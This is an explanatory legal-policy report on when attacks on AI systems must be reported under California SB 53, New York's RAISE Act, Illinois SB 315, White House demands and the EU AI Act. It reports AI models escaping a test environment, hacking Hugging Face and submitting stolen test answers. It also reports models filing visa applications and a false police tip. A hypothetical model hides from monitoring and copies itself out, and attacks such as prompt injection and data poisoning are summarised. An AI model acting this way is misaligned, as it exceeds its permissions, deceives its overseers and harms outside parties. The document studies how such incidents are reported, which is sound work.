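# When a cyberattack on an AI system must be reported, and whether its source should matter

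## Attacks on AI systems and how incident reporting works

An AI system is a trained model together with the software, data, accounts and machines that let people use it. Attackers target these systems for the same reasons they target banks and hospitals, and more recently because a model that may have cost a great deal to train can be copied onto a few disks. Long-standing laws in many countries require companies to report certain security incidents to a public authority, often within days. Since 2024 the European Union and several US states have added duties for the companies that build the most capable models. These laws developed separately and differ on whether an attack on a model counts, how much harm it must do before it has to be reported, and how soon the report is due. A company whose model is stolen may therefore have to file several reports or none.

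### What an attacker can target

Security specialists sort attacks by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see or copy something. Integrity means that data and software stay as their owner intended, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies this scheme to AI. It uses the term "privacy compromises" instead of confidentiality and lists supply-chain attacks separately.

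The most valuable target is usually the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Whoever copies them can run the model. If an intruder gets into a developer's storage and copies the weights to an outside server, this is exfiltration, the copying of data out of a system without permission. It damages only confidentiality; the original file stays where it was, and customers notice nothing.

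Attackers can also work more slowly, through training data. An attacker might plant doctored examples in a public collection of code so that a coding model trained on it later writes a security flaw whenever a certain phrase appears. This is called data poisoning. It damages the model's integrity, and also its availability if the model becomes useless. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) classes poisoning as persistent, because the bad behaviour stays in the model after training, and attacks through prompts as transient. A poisoning can therefore be discovered, and so reported, months after it happened.

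Many commercial models are hosted, meaning they run on the provider's or a cloud company's machines and customers use them over a network. An attacker can abuse the customer interface without breaking into anything. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that the model will process. For example, an email assistant might open a message containing a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox, and follow it. This would damage confidentiality, the only property that *Extending the Formalism* lists for prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues list it under all three properties, which seems right because the same trick can also make the assistant delete mail or stop working.

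The hosted interface also exposes a model to distillation attacks, in which a rival collects the model's answers in bulk, against the provider's terms, to train its own model. Distillation is a form of model extraction, which *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes as an effort to replicate what a proprietary model does or to recover its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues classify extraction as a privacy compromise. It is an unusual one, because the provider may have been willing to sell every answer collected.

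User accounts and keys are a more ordinary target. For example, if an engineer leaves an access key (a string of characters that identifies a customer's software to the provider) in a public code file, a stranger could breach confidentiality by using it to read that customer's stored conversations. With an administrator's key, the stranger could also change the system or switch it off. Researchers may give too little weight to this kind of break-in. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* points out that most of the attacks academics study rely on a model's gradients, the quantities used to adjust it during training, and that real attackers may not work this way.

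Attackers can also use suppliers' software, since developers build on other people's code libraries, cloud services and pretrained models. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) describes an attacker who distributes a malicious model containing code that compromises the machine of whoever uses it. The attack immediately damages integrity, and then whatever else the machine can reach. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists 22 types of supply-chain threat, including tampered files and tampered build pipelines, the automated steps that turn source code into a finished product.

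### Attacks on a model and attacks by one

The AI system is the target in all of these cases, but it can also cause harm. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for a NIST workshop, call these two roles "AI as the object" and "AI as the subject". For attacks on AI, they use a definition from a US government playbook. It covers any event that unlawfully puts one of the three properties at risk, or is about to, in the AI system itself, in another system that it supports or has created, or in the data that either one holds. This definition doesn't require harm, so a theft that staff interrupt halfway still counts, but their working definition for incidents that AI causes does. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile similarly separates securing AI components from thwarting AI-enabled attacks. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose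 AI*, distinguish security, which protects AI systems from outsiders, from safety, which protects outsiders from AI systems.

Real incidents do not always fit neatly into one category. Raunak and Cihon classify model theft as an attack on AI, but they classify distillation as misuse when its purpose is to make an uncensored copy of a model, although the provider would see much the same surge of queries in both cases. The attacker may also be an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks through software tools with little supervision. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that OpenAI's systems broke out of a testing environment in July 2026 and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The same event was an incident caused by its own AI for OpenAI and an ordinary intrusion for Hugging Face.

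Some laws put both kinds of incident under one definition. California, New York and Illinois each require frontier developers, companies that train models using more computing power than a threshold set in the law, to report a "critical safety incident". The three definitions are identical, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, and they cover theft of weights as well as a model's own misbehaviour. The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident", and the explanatory text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 115* covers in one paragraph both serious incidents that a model causes and protecting the model against leaks, unauthorised access and theft.

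Lawmakers most likely joined attacks and accidents because they had outcomes in mind. A stolen model in the hands of a criminal and a model that slips its developer's control could lead to the same deaths. Joining them also means a company doesn't have to classify a mixed event before reporting it. Wei and Heim give the example of a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safety rules) that leads to property damage. The drawback is that a theft that causes no immediate harm is judged by criteria designed for accidents. According to Arnold and Llerena, three of the four categories in the state definition require actual harm.

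### What reports are for

The basic case for compulsory reporting, according to Arnold and Llerena, is that AI companies know far more about their technology and its risks than governments do, and may be reluctant to disclose what went wrong. Governments can use the reports in several ways. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), on its web page about the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), lists sending help to victims, spotting trends across industries and warning other potential victims. The Cyber Threat Alliance's *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework* (2022), written by a group of security companies and nonprofits to advise CISA, adds measuring harm and informing policy, but cautions that these purposes call for different levels of detail. A warning is useful only if it goes out quickly with the technical facts that other companies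 can check for, while a study of trends can wait months but needs comparable answers from everyone.

Some governments also want reports so they can hold companies to account, which conflicts with the other purposes of reporting. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical US industries and found that few served both learning and accountability, because a company that expects a fine has reason not to report. Accountability can still work, however. They cite a study by Kesari in which mandatory reporting of cyber incidents to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred careless practice. It is hard to tell how far this result applies to AI, since a stolen model produces no identity-theft complaints to count.

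### The parts of a reporting duty

Any reporting law must first define who is covered. It may do this by industry, by size or, for frontier developers, by the computing power used in training. The Cyber Threat Alliance suggested that CISA cover organisations in critical sectors with more than 50 employees, more than 1,000 customers or revenue above $5 million.

The trigger is the legal description of an event that must be reported. Many triggers include a harm threshold, which is a minimum amount of injury, damage or disruption. The Cyber Threat Alliance's proposed trigger requires an incident to have an undesired effect on a digital system and also to cause material loss of, or unauthorised access to, something important, such as trade secrets, revenue or business operations. A model's weights would very probably qualify as trade secrets, so an attack that copied them could meet this trigger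 without injuring anyone. Small differences in wording have large effects. Wei and Heim report that, according to Kesari's study, where state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies did not report thefts even when the thief also took the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

The reporting clock is the time allowed for a report, counted from a stated moment. That moment matters as much as the number of hours. CIRCIA directs CISA to write rules giving companies 72 hours from when they reasonably believe an incident occurred, and a company can investigate for some time before it forms that belief. Clocks also vary widely within one country. A 2023 review by the US Department of Homeland Security found 45 federal reporting requirements administered by 22 agencies, according to Skadden's *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization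 of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023). The deadlines ran from one hour to 60 days, and some rules only required reporting "promptly", according to the law firm Wiley's *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting*.

Reports may go to a regulator, a security agency, a prosecutor or the affected customers, and the choice of recipient influences how much people disclose. Wei and Heim point to US aviation, where NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs a voluntary reporting system that has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA's railway version of the system attracted only 23 of 800 companies, so a trusted recipient is not enough to secure participation.

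The most complete model for the contents of a report comes from finance. The *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025), from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, defines 87 items of information, 39 of them optional, and spreads them over initial, intermediate and final reports. The initial report is short because the company knows little at that point and its staff should be dealing with the attack. The Cyber Threat Alliance likewise expects companies to correct their reports as they learn more. It would make some technical details, including the name of the attacking group, optional, at least for companies without the expertise to supply them.

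The last part of incident reporting is protecting what is reported. A report may describe a weakness that nobody has yet fixed. For this reason, *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026), a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, stresses confidentiality, though it leaves the security measures to each authority. Protection can also mean limits on using a report against the company or person that sent it. For example, when the US aviation regulator enforces its rules, it cannot use the reports that NASA collects, with some exceptions.

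### Three meanings of "source"

The source of an attack can mean, among other things, the actor responsible, such as a named criminal gang or a particular employee, or the place the traffic came from, such as a rented server in Amsterdam. Attribution means working out who or what carried out an attack, and how certain that conclusion is. An address identifies a machine or an account, but not who was using it. For example, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face had also got into a customer's account on the cloud platform Modal. That customer was not the attacker.

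Finally, "source" can mean the kind of cause: an outsider, an insider, a supplier, an accident or an AI agent. If an employee publishes a model's weights by mistake, for example, the leak is an accident and there is no attacker to find.

On the Financial Stability Board's form, companies enter network addresses as evidence, choose the type of cause from a list that includes insider threats, human error and security failures at a supplier, and can enter "unknown" in a separate field for origin. The form also separates the event from its cause. For example, phishing, the use of fake messages to obtain passwords, is a cause, and the data breach that follows is the event, so a company can report the breach before it has found the phishing. The list of causes has no entry for an AI agent acting on its own. A company would have to choose something like "unspecified malicious act", even though it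 may be unclear whether the act was malicious.

A reporting law's trigger could depend on the source in any of these senses. A source-neutral rule has the same trigger whatever the source of the breach.

### An invented example

At 09:00 on Monday 1 February 2027, a large frontier developer finds that someone has copied the weights of its hosted model. The company has shares listed in the United States and customers in the European Union. Whoever copied the weights used a contractor's credentials, and the traffic came through rented servers in three countries. Nobody is hurt, and the company is not aware that any personal data was taken. Its security staff at first suspect a foreign group, but on day 10 the evidence points to a former contractor.

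The attack harms only confidentiality, and the model keeps answering customers as before. By day 10, the suspected actor and the kind of cause have both changed, but the servers are still the same three sets of rented machines. A 72-hour deadline starting when the company found the copying would have expired at 09:00 on Thursday 4 February, when the foreign group was still the main suspect.

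## Checking United States laws written for AI developers

Three states have passed laws for companies like the developer in the invented example. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, a month before the theft. None of them would require a report on the morning of 1 February, because a stolen model counts as a critical safety incident only once somebody has died or been injured.

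### What California counts

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. The statute, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to report critical safety incidents involving their frontier models to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An event is a critical safety incident if it fits any one of four categories.

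The category closest to the invented theft concerns model weights. It covers unauthorised access, unauthorised changes and exfiltration, but each only if it "results in death or bodily injury". An intruder could copy every weight, or alter them so that the model gives dangerous advice, and the developer would have nothing to report under this category unless someone was killed or injured as a result. It doesn't matter whether the intruder is an outsider, a contractor or another company's AI agent, as long as the access was unauthorised.

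The injury condition is also hard to apply. A thief will run the copied model on machines the developer can't monitor. If someone then uses it to plan a poisoning, the developer may never find out that its model was involved, and the reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident.

Another category is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised. Under the statute, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A frontier model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, evading its developer's control, or committing a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight.

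The theft of a very expensive model could perhaps reach $1 billion by itself, since "property" in SB 53 includes intangible property and so might cover the weights. But a person copying files is not a model doing something on the statute's list, and the statute excludes a fall in the value of a company's shares. The theft might qualify if the thief were an AI agent built on a frontier model, because unsupervised theft is on the list. Even then, it is debatable whether a developer that still has the original file has suffered a "loss".

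Loss of control of a frontier model is a separate category that also requires death or bodily injury. The statute doesn't define "loss of control", but arguing that a stolen model is out of its developer's control wouldn't make more thefts reportable, because the injury condition is the same as for weights.

The remaining category doesn't require harm. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception in tests designed to provoke it doesn't count. This is the only part of the definition that could cover an event before anyone is harmed, and it applies only when the model itself is the source.

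A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it finds that the incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Read literally, it would not cover a developer that knows a terrorist group has copied its weights and is about to use them. Legislators almost certainly did not want that result, a court might avoid it, and any sensible company would call the police anyway.

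The report is short and gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to name an attacker and can amend the report later. Reports of critical safety incidents are exempt from California's public-records law, but a company that voluntarily reported a harmless theft might not get that exemption.

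A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

SB 53 could also require a company to report an attack because of the company's own commitments. Large frontier developers must describe in a published safety framework how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties", and they can be penalised for not following the framework. A company whose framework promised to tell the state about any stolen weights could therefore face a penalty for failing to do so.

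### How New York and Illinois differ

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, confirms that the New York law's definition of a critical safety incident matches California's, although Gluck's paraphrase of the California text adds loss of property to the loss-of-control category, which the statute's reporting chapter doesn't include. The New York law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts universities' academic research.

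Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in the Senate that May, repeats California's four categories almost word for word. Summaries of the signed act agree with the amendment on the practical points. Illinois Senate GOP's *new law establishes ai safety and transparency standards* (2026) gives the same 72-hour deadline and recipients, and Carahsoft, a technology reseller, gives the same penalties.

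| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights count | Only after death or bodily injury | Only after death or bodily injury | Only after death or bodily injury |
| Reporting clock | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours from facts supporting a reasonable belief |
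| Imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

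The "reasonable belief" standard probably matters more than the number of hours allowed for reporting. In California, a developer can investigate until it has discovered an incident and then has another 15 days to report it. In the other two states, the reporting period starts once a reasonable person would conclude from the facts that an incident has occurred, which may be well before the company is certain.

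The two newer laws also cover models that someone else has modified, as a thief might. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the New York signing statement, under which a report on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. The Illinois amendment goes further and does not treat the original developer as the "frontier developer" of a version that an unaffiliated person has modified. Its drafters presumably had openly published models in mind. If a thief fine-tuned a stolen copy and hurt someone with it, the company could argue that it was not the frontier developer of that version. The argument looks weak, because the copying of the original weights would still be an incident involving the company's own model.

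### The invented theft under the state laws

At 09:00 on 1 February 2027, the developer knows that someone has copied its weights without permission. This meets one of the two conditions in the weights category, but the other requires that someone be hurt, and nobody is. No state reporting deadline therefore applies, including the 72-hour deadline that would have fallen at 09:00 on 4 February. This is still true on day 10, when suspicion moves from a foreign group to a former contractor.

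Suppose instead that on 20 March a criminal uses the stolen model to shut down a hospital's systems and a patient is injured. The developer learns all of this at 14:00 on 22 March. It would then have until 14:00 on 25 March to report to New York and Illinois, and until 6 April to report to California. By then the theft would be seven weeks old. The company might also dispute that the injury "resulted" from the copying, because a second crime came between them.

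The theft could be reportable at once if it had a different source. If the evidence on day 10 showed that the developer's own model had disguised its activity from the monitoring software and copied itself to the rented servers, the deception category might apply even if nobody had been hurt. The lost file and the danger from whoever now held it would be the same in either case.

### How New York dropped stolen weights

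New York nearly had a much broader rule. The bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 included theft of model weights, unauthorised access to them, their escape and their inadvertent release in its definition of "safety incident". These events counted even if no one was hurt, but they had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm", which the bill defined as death or serious injury to 100 people or $1 billion in damage.

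The hypothetical theft would probably have qualified, since a complete copy of a frontier model in unknown hands is fairly good evidence of increased risk. The company could have replied that a thief who only wants to sell the model cheaply doesn't threaten 100 lives, but that dispute would have been about risk and wouldn't have depended on an injury. The words "inadvertent release" would also have covered an employee who published the weights by mistake. The final text refers to unauthorised access and exfiltration, and it is unclear whether it would cover such a mistake even if someone were hurt.

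The legislature and Governor Hochul removed the list during negotiations. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The compromise used much of the California text. It also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a company $1 million, where the bill had allowed $10 million, and the limit for later violations is $3 million instead of $30 million.

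Hochul had proposed giving companies 15 days to report and requiring reports only of incidents that had definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators secured a 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief standard, both of which the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents as improvements on California's law. For stolen weights this was still a poor compromise, because a company has to report a theft only if it has already injured someone.

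The stated reason for the rewrite was consistency with California. Nobody involved appears to have given a separate reason for the change on weights. One possible reason is that "unauthorised access" alone could include an engineer opening the wrong folder, and a state office would learn little from hundreds of such reports. That would justify excluding trivial access, but it doesn't explain why a completed theft of weights should be reportable only if it causes death or injury.

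SB 53 may contain a trace of a broader draft too. Its whistleblower chapter, which protects certain employees who report dangers, has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which also includes interference with weights that causes "damage to, or loss of, property". This wider definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but it creates no duty to report. The two definitions seem to differ because an amendment changed one chapter and not the other. If so, California once considered covering thefts that caused only financial loss.

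### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable

The state definition had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena wrote that month that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the hack under the state laws. They discuss the three laws together, but only California's was in force at the time.

Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the three categories that require harm do not apply. Arnold and Llerena then divide the deception category into three elements, all of which must be present.

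They first ask whether the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. They think this is possible, because the models bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But they add that the models may just have used every available means to solve the task, and that the public accounts don't reveal whether the models tried to hide what they did. The case for deception is probably weaker than this suggests, because the statute requires the deception to be the means of subversion. Breaking out through an unknown software flaw subverted a control, but it wasn't necessarily deceptive, just as breaking a window to enter a house doesn't necessarily deceive the owner. Submitting stolen answers would have been deceptive, but it would have misled OpenAI about the models' ability rather than subverting a control. To meet the statute's requirement,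 one would have to treat the test itself as a form of monitoring or find evidence that the models concealed their escape.

The next element is that the behaviour took place outside an evaluation "designed to elicit" it. The models were taking a test of offensive hacking at the time. Arnold and Llerena think this element is arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment and did not, as far as they know, plan for an attack on a real company. This seems right. OpenAI could reply that a test of hacking skill invites a model to break through barriers, but the statute refers to deceiving the developer, which is a different behaviour.

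Arnold and Llerena regard the last element, a demonstration of materially increased catastrophic risk, as the hardest to satisfy. They argue that the event, with limited financial damage and no injuries, falls far short of the mass harm described in the statute. This is the least convincing part of their argument, because the deception category is meant to cover events without harm, so a lack of harm can't count for much against it. The definition of catastrophic risk also includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading the developer's control, and the models did both. OpenAI would have a better defence if it relied on the word "increased". If the company already knew that its models could do this, the breach may have confirmed a known risk without demonstrating a larger one.

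Arnold and Llerena's conclusion that the duty was doubtful still holds, but mainly because of the deception element. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) likewise found at the end of November that no breakout by an AI agent had clearly met the state definition. Arnold and Llerena's broader complaint is hard to answer, because the authorities often need a report to find out whether a model deceived anyone or whether the risk has grown, yet the law requires a report only once those findings have been made.

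They consider only OpenAI's duty to report as the developer of the attacking models. Hugging Face, the victim, had even less reason to report under these laws. It is mainly a platform that hosts other people's models, and SB 53 would not apply to it unless it had trained a model above the computing threshold.

### The White House demand of October 2026

No federal statute serves the same purpose. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, September 2026) found no broad federal duty on AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models before it causes concrete harm. Three weeks later, the White House announced what sounded like such a duty.

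Anthropic disclosed that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, and that an Anthropic model had also sent a false homicide tip to police in Philadelphia. On 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had recently created, responded that "SI [super intelligence] companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and then fix any harm. They called this "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints their statement in full.

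The legal basis is unclear. The statement cites no statute and sets no penalty, and Curi and colleagues noted that it left enforcement unexplained. It mentions a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading AI companies, presumably the accord that Trump signed in late September with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary and concerned with internal controls, audits and board oversight. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Trump has called it "morally binding". A voluntary agreement about audits is a weak basis for compulsory incident reports, especially from companies that never signed it.

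Companies may still hesitate to ignore the demand. Andrew Ferguson, who helps lead the task force, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Merken and Scarcella point out that the commission can pursue a company that misrepresents its safety by concealing known security weaknesses.

The statement also doesn't give a starting point for "immediately". Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that Anthropic's model sent the Philadelphia tip in July, the company detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October. Anthropic was fairly prompt if measured from detection, but the police complained of a delay of about two months.

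It is also unclear whether "incidents involving their models" includes attacks on models. Literally it does, since a theft of weights involves the model, but the context suggests otherwise. The task force was responding to things a model had done, and it told companies to work with the "affected systems" and compensate for damage, which makes little sense when the company is the victim. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described the demand as covering "rogue behavior".

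Later plans support the wider reading. At the task force's first formal meeting, on 15 October, Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael was assigned to build a reporting system for the companies. Stan reports that it should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are mostly things people do to AI systems. Attendees did not discuss any new laws or rules.

A day later, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published voluntary guidance that separates the two kinds of event. Hoefer explains that the AI system is the source of a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if no one outside the company is affected. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or information is the target. Actions that an attacker directs, for example through a prompt injection, don't count as the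 primary cause of a control incident. The guidance sets up channels for reporting control incidents and near misses. These channels could cover a model that copied its own weights without instruction, but not a contractor's theft of weights, which would be an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

By November the administration's tone had softened. The task force met again on 12 November and discussed ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cites Reuters. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's blog, instead describes advice that federal agencies limit liability for 12 months for AI companies that report voluntarily. The two accounts differ on who is supposed to report, and the blog is the weaker source. Both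 describe encouragement, which is hard to reconcile with a duty that was "not optional" five weeks earlier. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts.

A finished federal system could replace the state reports. SB 53 lets California's emergency office accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. The Illinois amendment has a similar provision but also requires the federal rules to include independent audits.

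The task force has until 12 February 2027, 120 days from its October meeting, to decide how the government should handle the technology. The developer in the invented example would therefore discover the theft while the federal rules were still unsettled. The developer would still be wise to tell the task force on 1 February, because the October wording is broad enough to cover a stolen model and a short notice takes little effort. If it kept quiet, the government would struggle to name a law written for AI developers that the developer had broken.

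## Checking the European Union's AI Act

The developer in the invented example has customers in the European Union, so it also has to check the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act has much the same gap as the American state laws, because its definition of a reportable event lists kinds of harm and does not include the theft of a model. But most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. Whether the theft is reportable in Europe therefore depends largely on whether the company signed.

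### Two routes to a report

Article 55(1)(c) is the provision that matters for a frontier developer. It covers providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web copy of the relevant part of the code, reproduces a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They assumed that the duties would reach only 5 to 15 companies, and they also cited estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years.

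Article 55 requires these providers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal. Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The article doesn't set a deadline in days.

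Article 73 sets separate reporting rules for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They report to national market surveillance authorities, and here the Act does set deadlines, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* gives as 15 days in general, 10 after a death and two for the gravest disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must not alter the system in a way that could hamper a later search for the cause until it has told the authorities. A company whose general-purpose model's weights were stolen would rarely have to report under Article 73, because such a model is not in itself a high-risk system. A customer who had built hiring software on the model would not have to report either, because the software would work as before.

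Article 73 probably has little practical effect yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but that summer the first major amendment to the Act came into force, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026). This was almost certainly the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's 2025 proposal for a package of changes to EU digital laws. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that one duty for organisations that use high-risk systems now starts on 2 December 2027. Incident reporting for the same systems very likely starts then too. The amendment seems not to have changed Article 55. In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) described the "without undue delay" duty as already in force.

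The guidance on Article 73 is also unfinished. The Commission published a draft in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, and a Commission document on easing compliance with the Act lists the guidance as still in preparation. Even the final version may not help with stolen weights, because the draft says it doesn't deal with Article 55 (European Commission, 2025).

### A definition made up of harms

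Both routes use the definition of "serious incident" in Article 3(49). It means an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results, which BABL AI's *EU Commission Seeks Feedback on Draft Guidance for AI Incident Reporting* (2025) sets out in one place:

- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
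- an infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A security breach can count as the incident, but the provider has to report it only if it leads to one of the four results. In the hypothetical theft, nobody is hurt, no power station stops, and, as far as the company knows, the thief took no personal data.

The remaining ground for reporting is harm to property. The weights are extremely valuable, and a rival that runs a copy could take away much of their value. But the developer still has the original file, and the Act doesn't say whether "property" includes trade secrets, whereas California's law expressly includes intangible property. A developer could reasonably report on this ground, but the AI Office would have a harder time punishing one that didn't.

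The words "of an AI system" also cause difficulty, because the Act distinguishes models from the systems built around them, and Article 55, which is about models, relies on a definition written for systems. A thief who gets in through the machines that serve customers has probably caused an incident of an AI system, but this is less clear if the thief copies a backup from storage.

The explanatory text in Recital 115 suggests that lawmakers did not think of theft as something to report. In an unofficial online copy of the recital, the duty to report arises when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The recital covers theft in a separate passage on protecting the model and its physical infrastructure, and Article 55 also requires adequate cybersecurity. A developer could therefore break the law by protecting its weights poorly and still have no duty to tell anyone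 they had been stolen.

The definition is broader than the American ones in that an indirect link to the harm is enough. If a criminal later hurts someone with a stolen model, the company would find it difficult to argue that the second crime broke the chain of causation.

### Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach

The Commission published the final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Commitment 9 of its Safety and Security chapter covers serious incidents. According to act legal's summary, signatories have five days to report a "serious cybersecurity breach (including exfiltration of model weights, cyberattacks)". The summary doesn't mention injury or any particular kind of attacker.

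| Event | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (systemic-risk models) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights | No entry | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

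The deadlines show that the drafters adopted the harms listed in the Act, along with their time limits, and added a category that is not in Article 3(49).

That addition can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, the five days apply only to a breach that has already led to one of the four harms, so the code merely sets a faster deadline for certain serious incidents. This fits the hierarchy of the texts, since a voluntary code can't amend a regulation, but it makes the five-day category almost redundant. The ten-day limit would already cover a breach that led to a death, and the drafters had no obvious reason to single out stolen weights if a theft counted only after it had caused one of those harms.

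On the wide reading, signatories have promised to report serious breaches as such. This reading is favoured by the code's recitals, under which signatories are to interpret every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A frontier model held by unknown parties is plainly such a risk. The wide reading is better for a company that has signed the code, and prudent in any case.

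The promise does not bind providers that have not signed the code. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may show compliance in other ways. The Act's definition still applies to them. The Commission can fine even signatories only for breaching the Act. A signatory that missed the five-day deadline after a harmless theft would break a commitment and damage its standing with the AI Office, but the missed deadline alone probably would not be an offence. Act legal calls the commitments "binding obligations" but also calls the code a voluntary tool. Both descriptions are partly right, because signing gives a company an accepted way to prove compliance, which it would lose by ignoring the terms.

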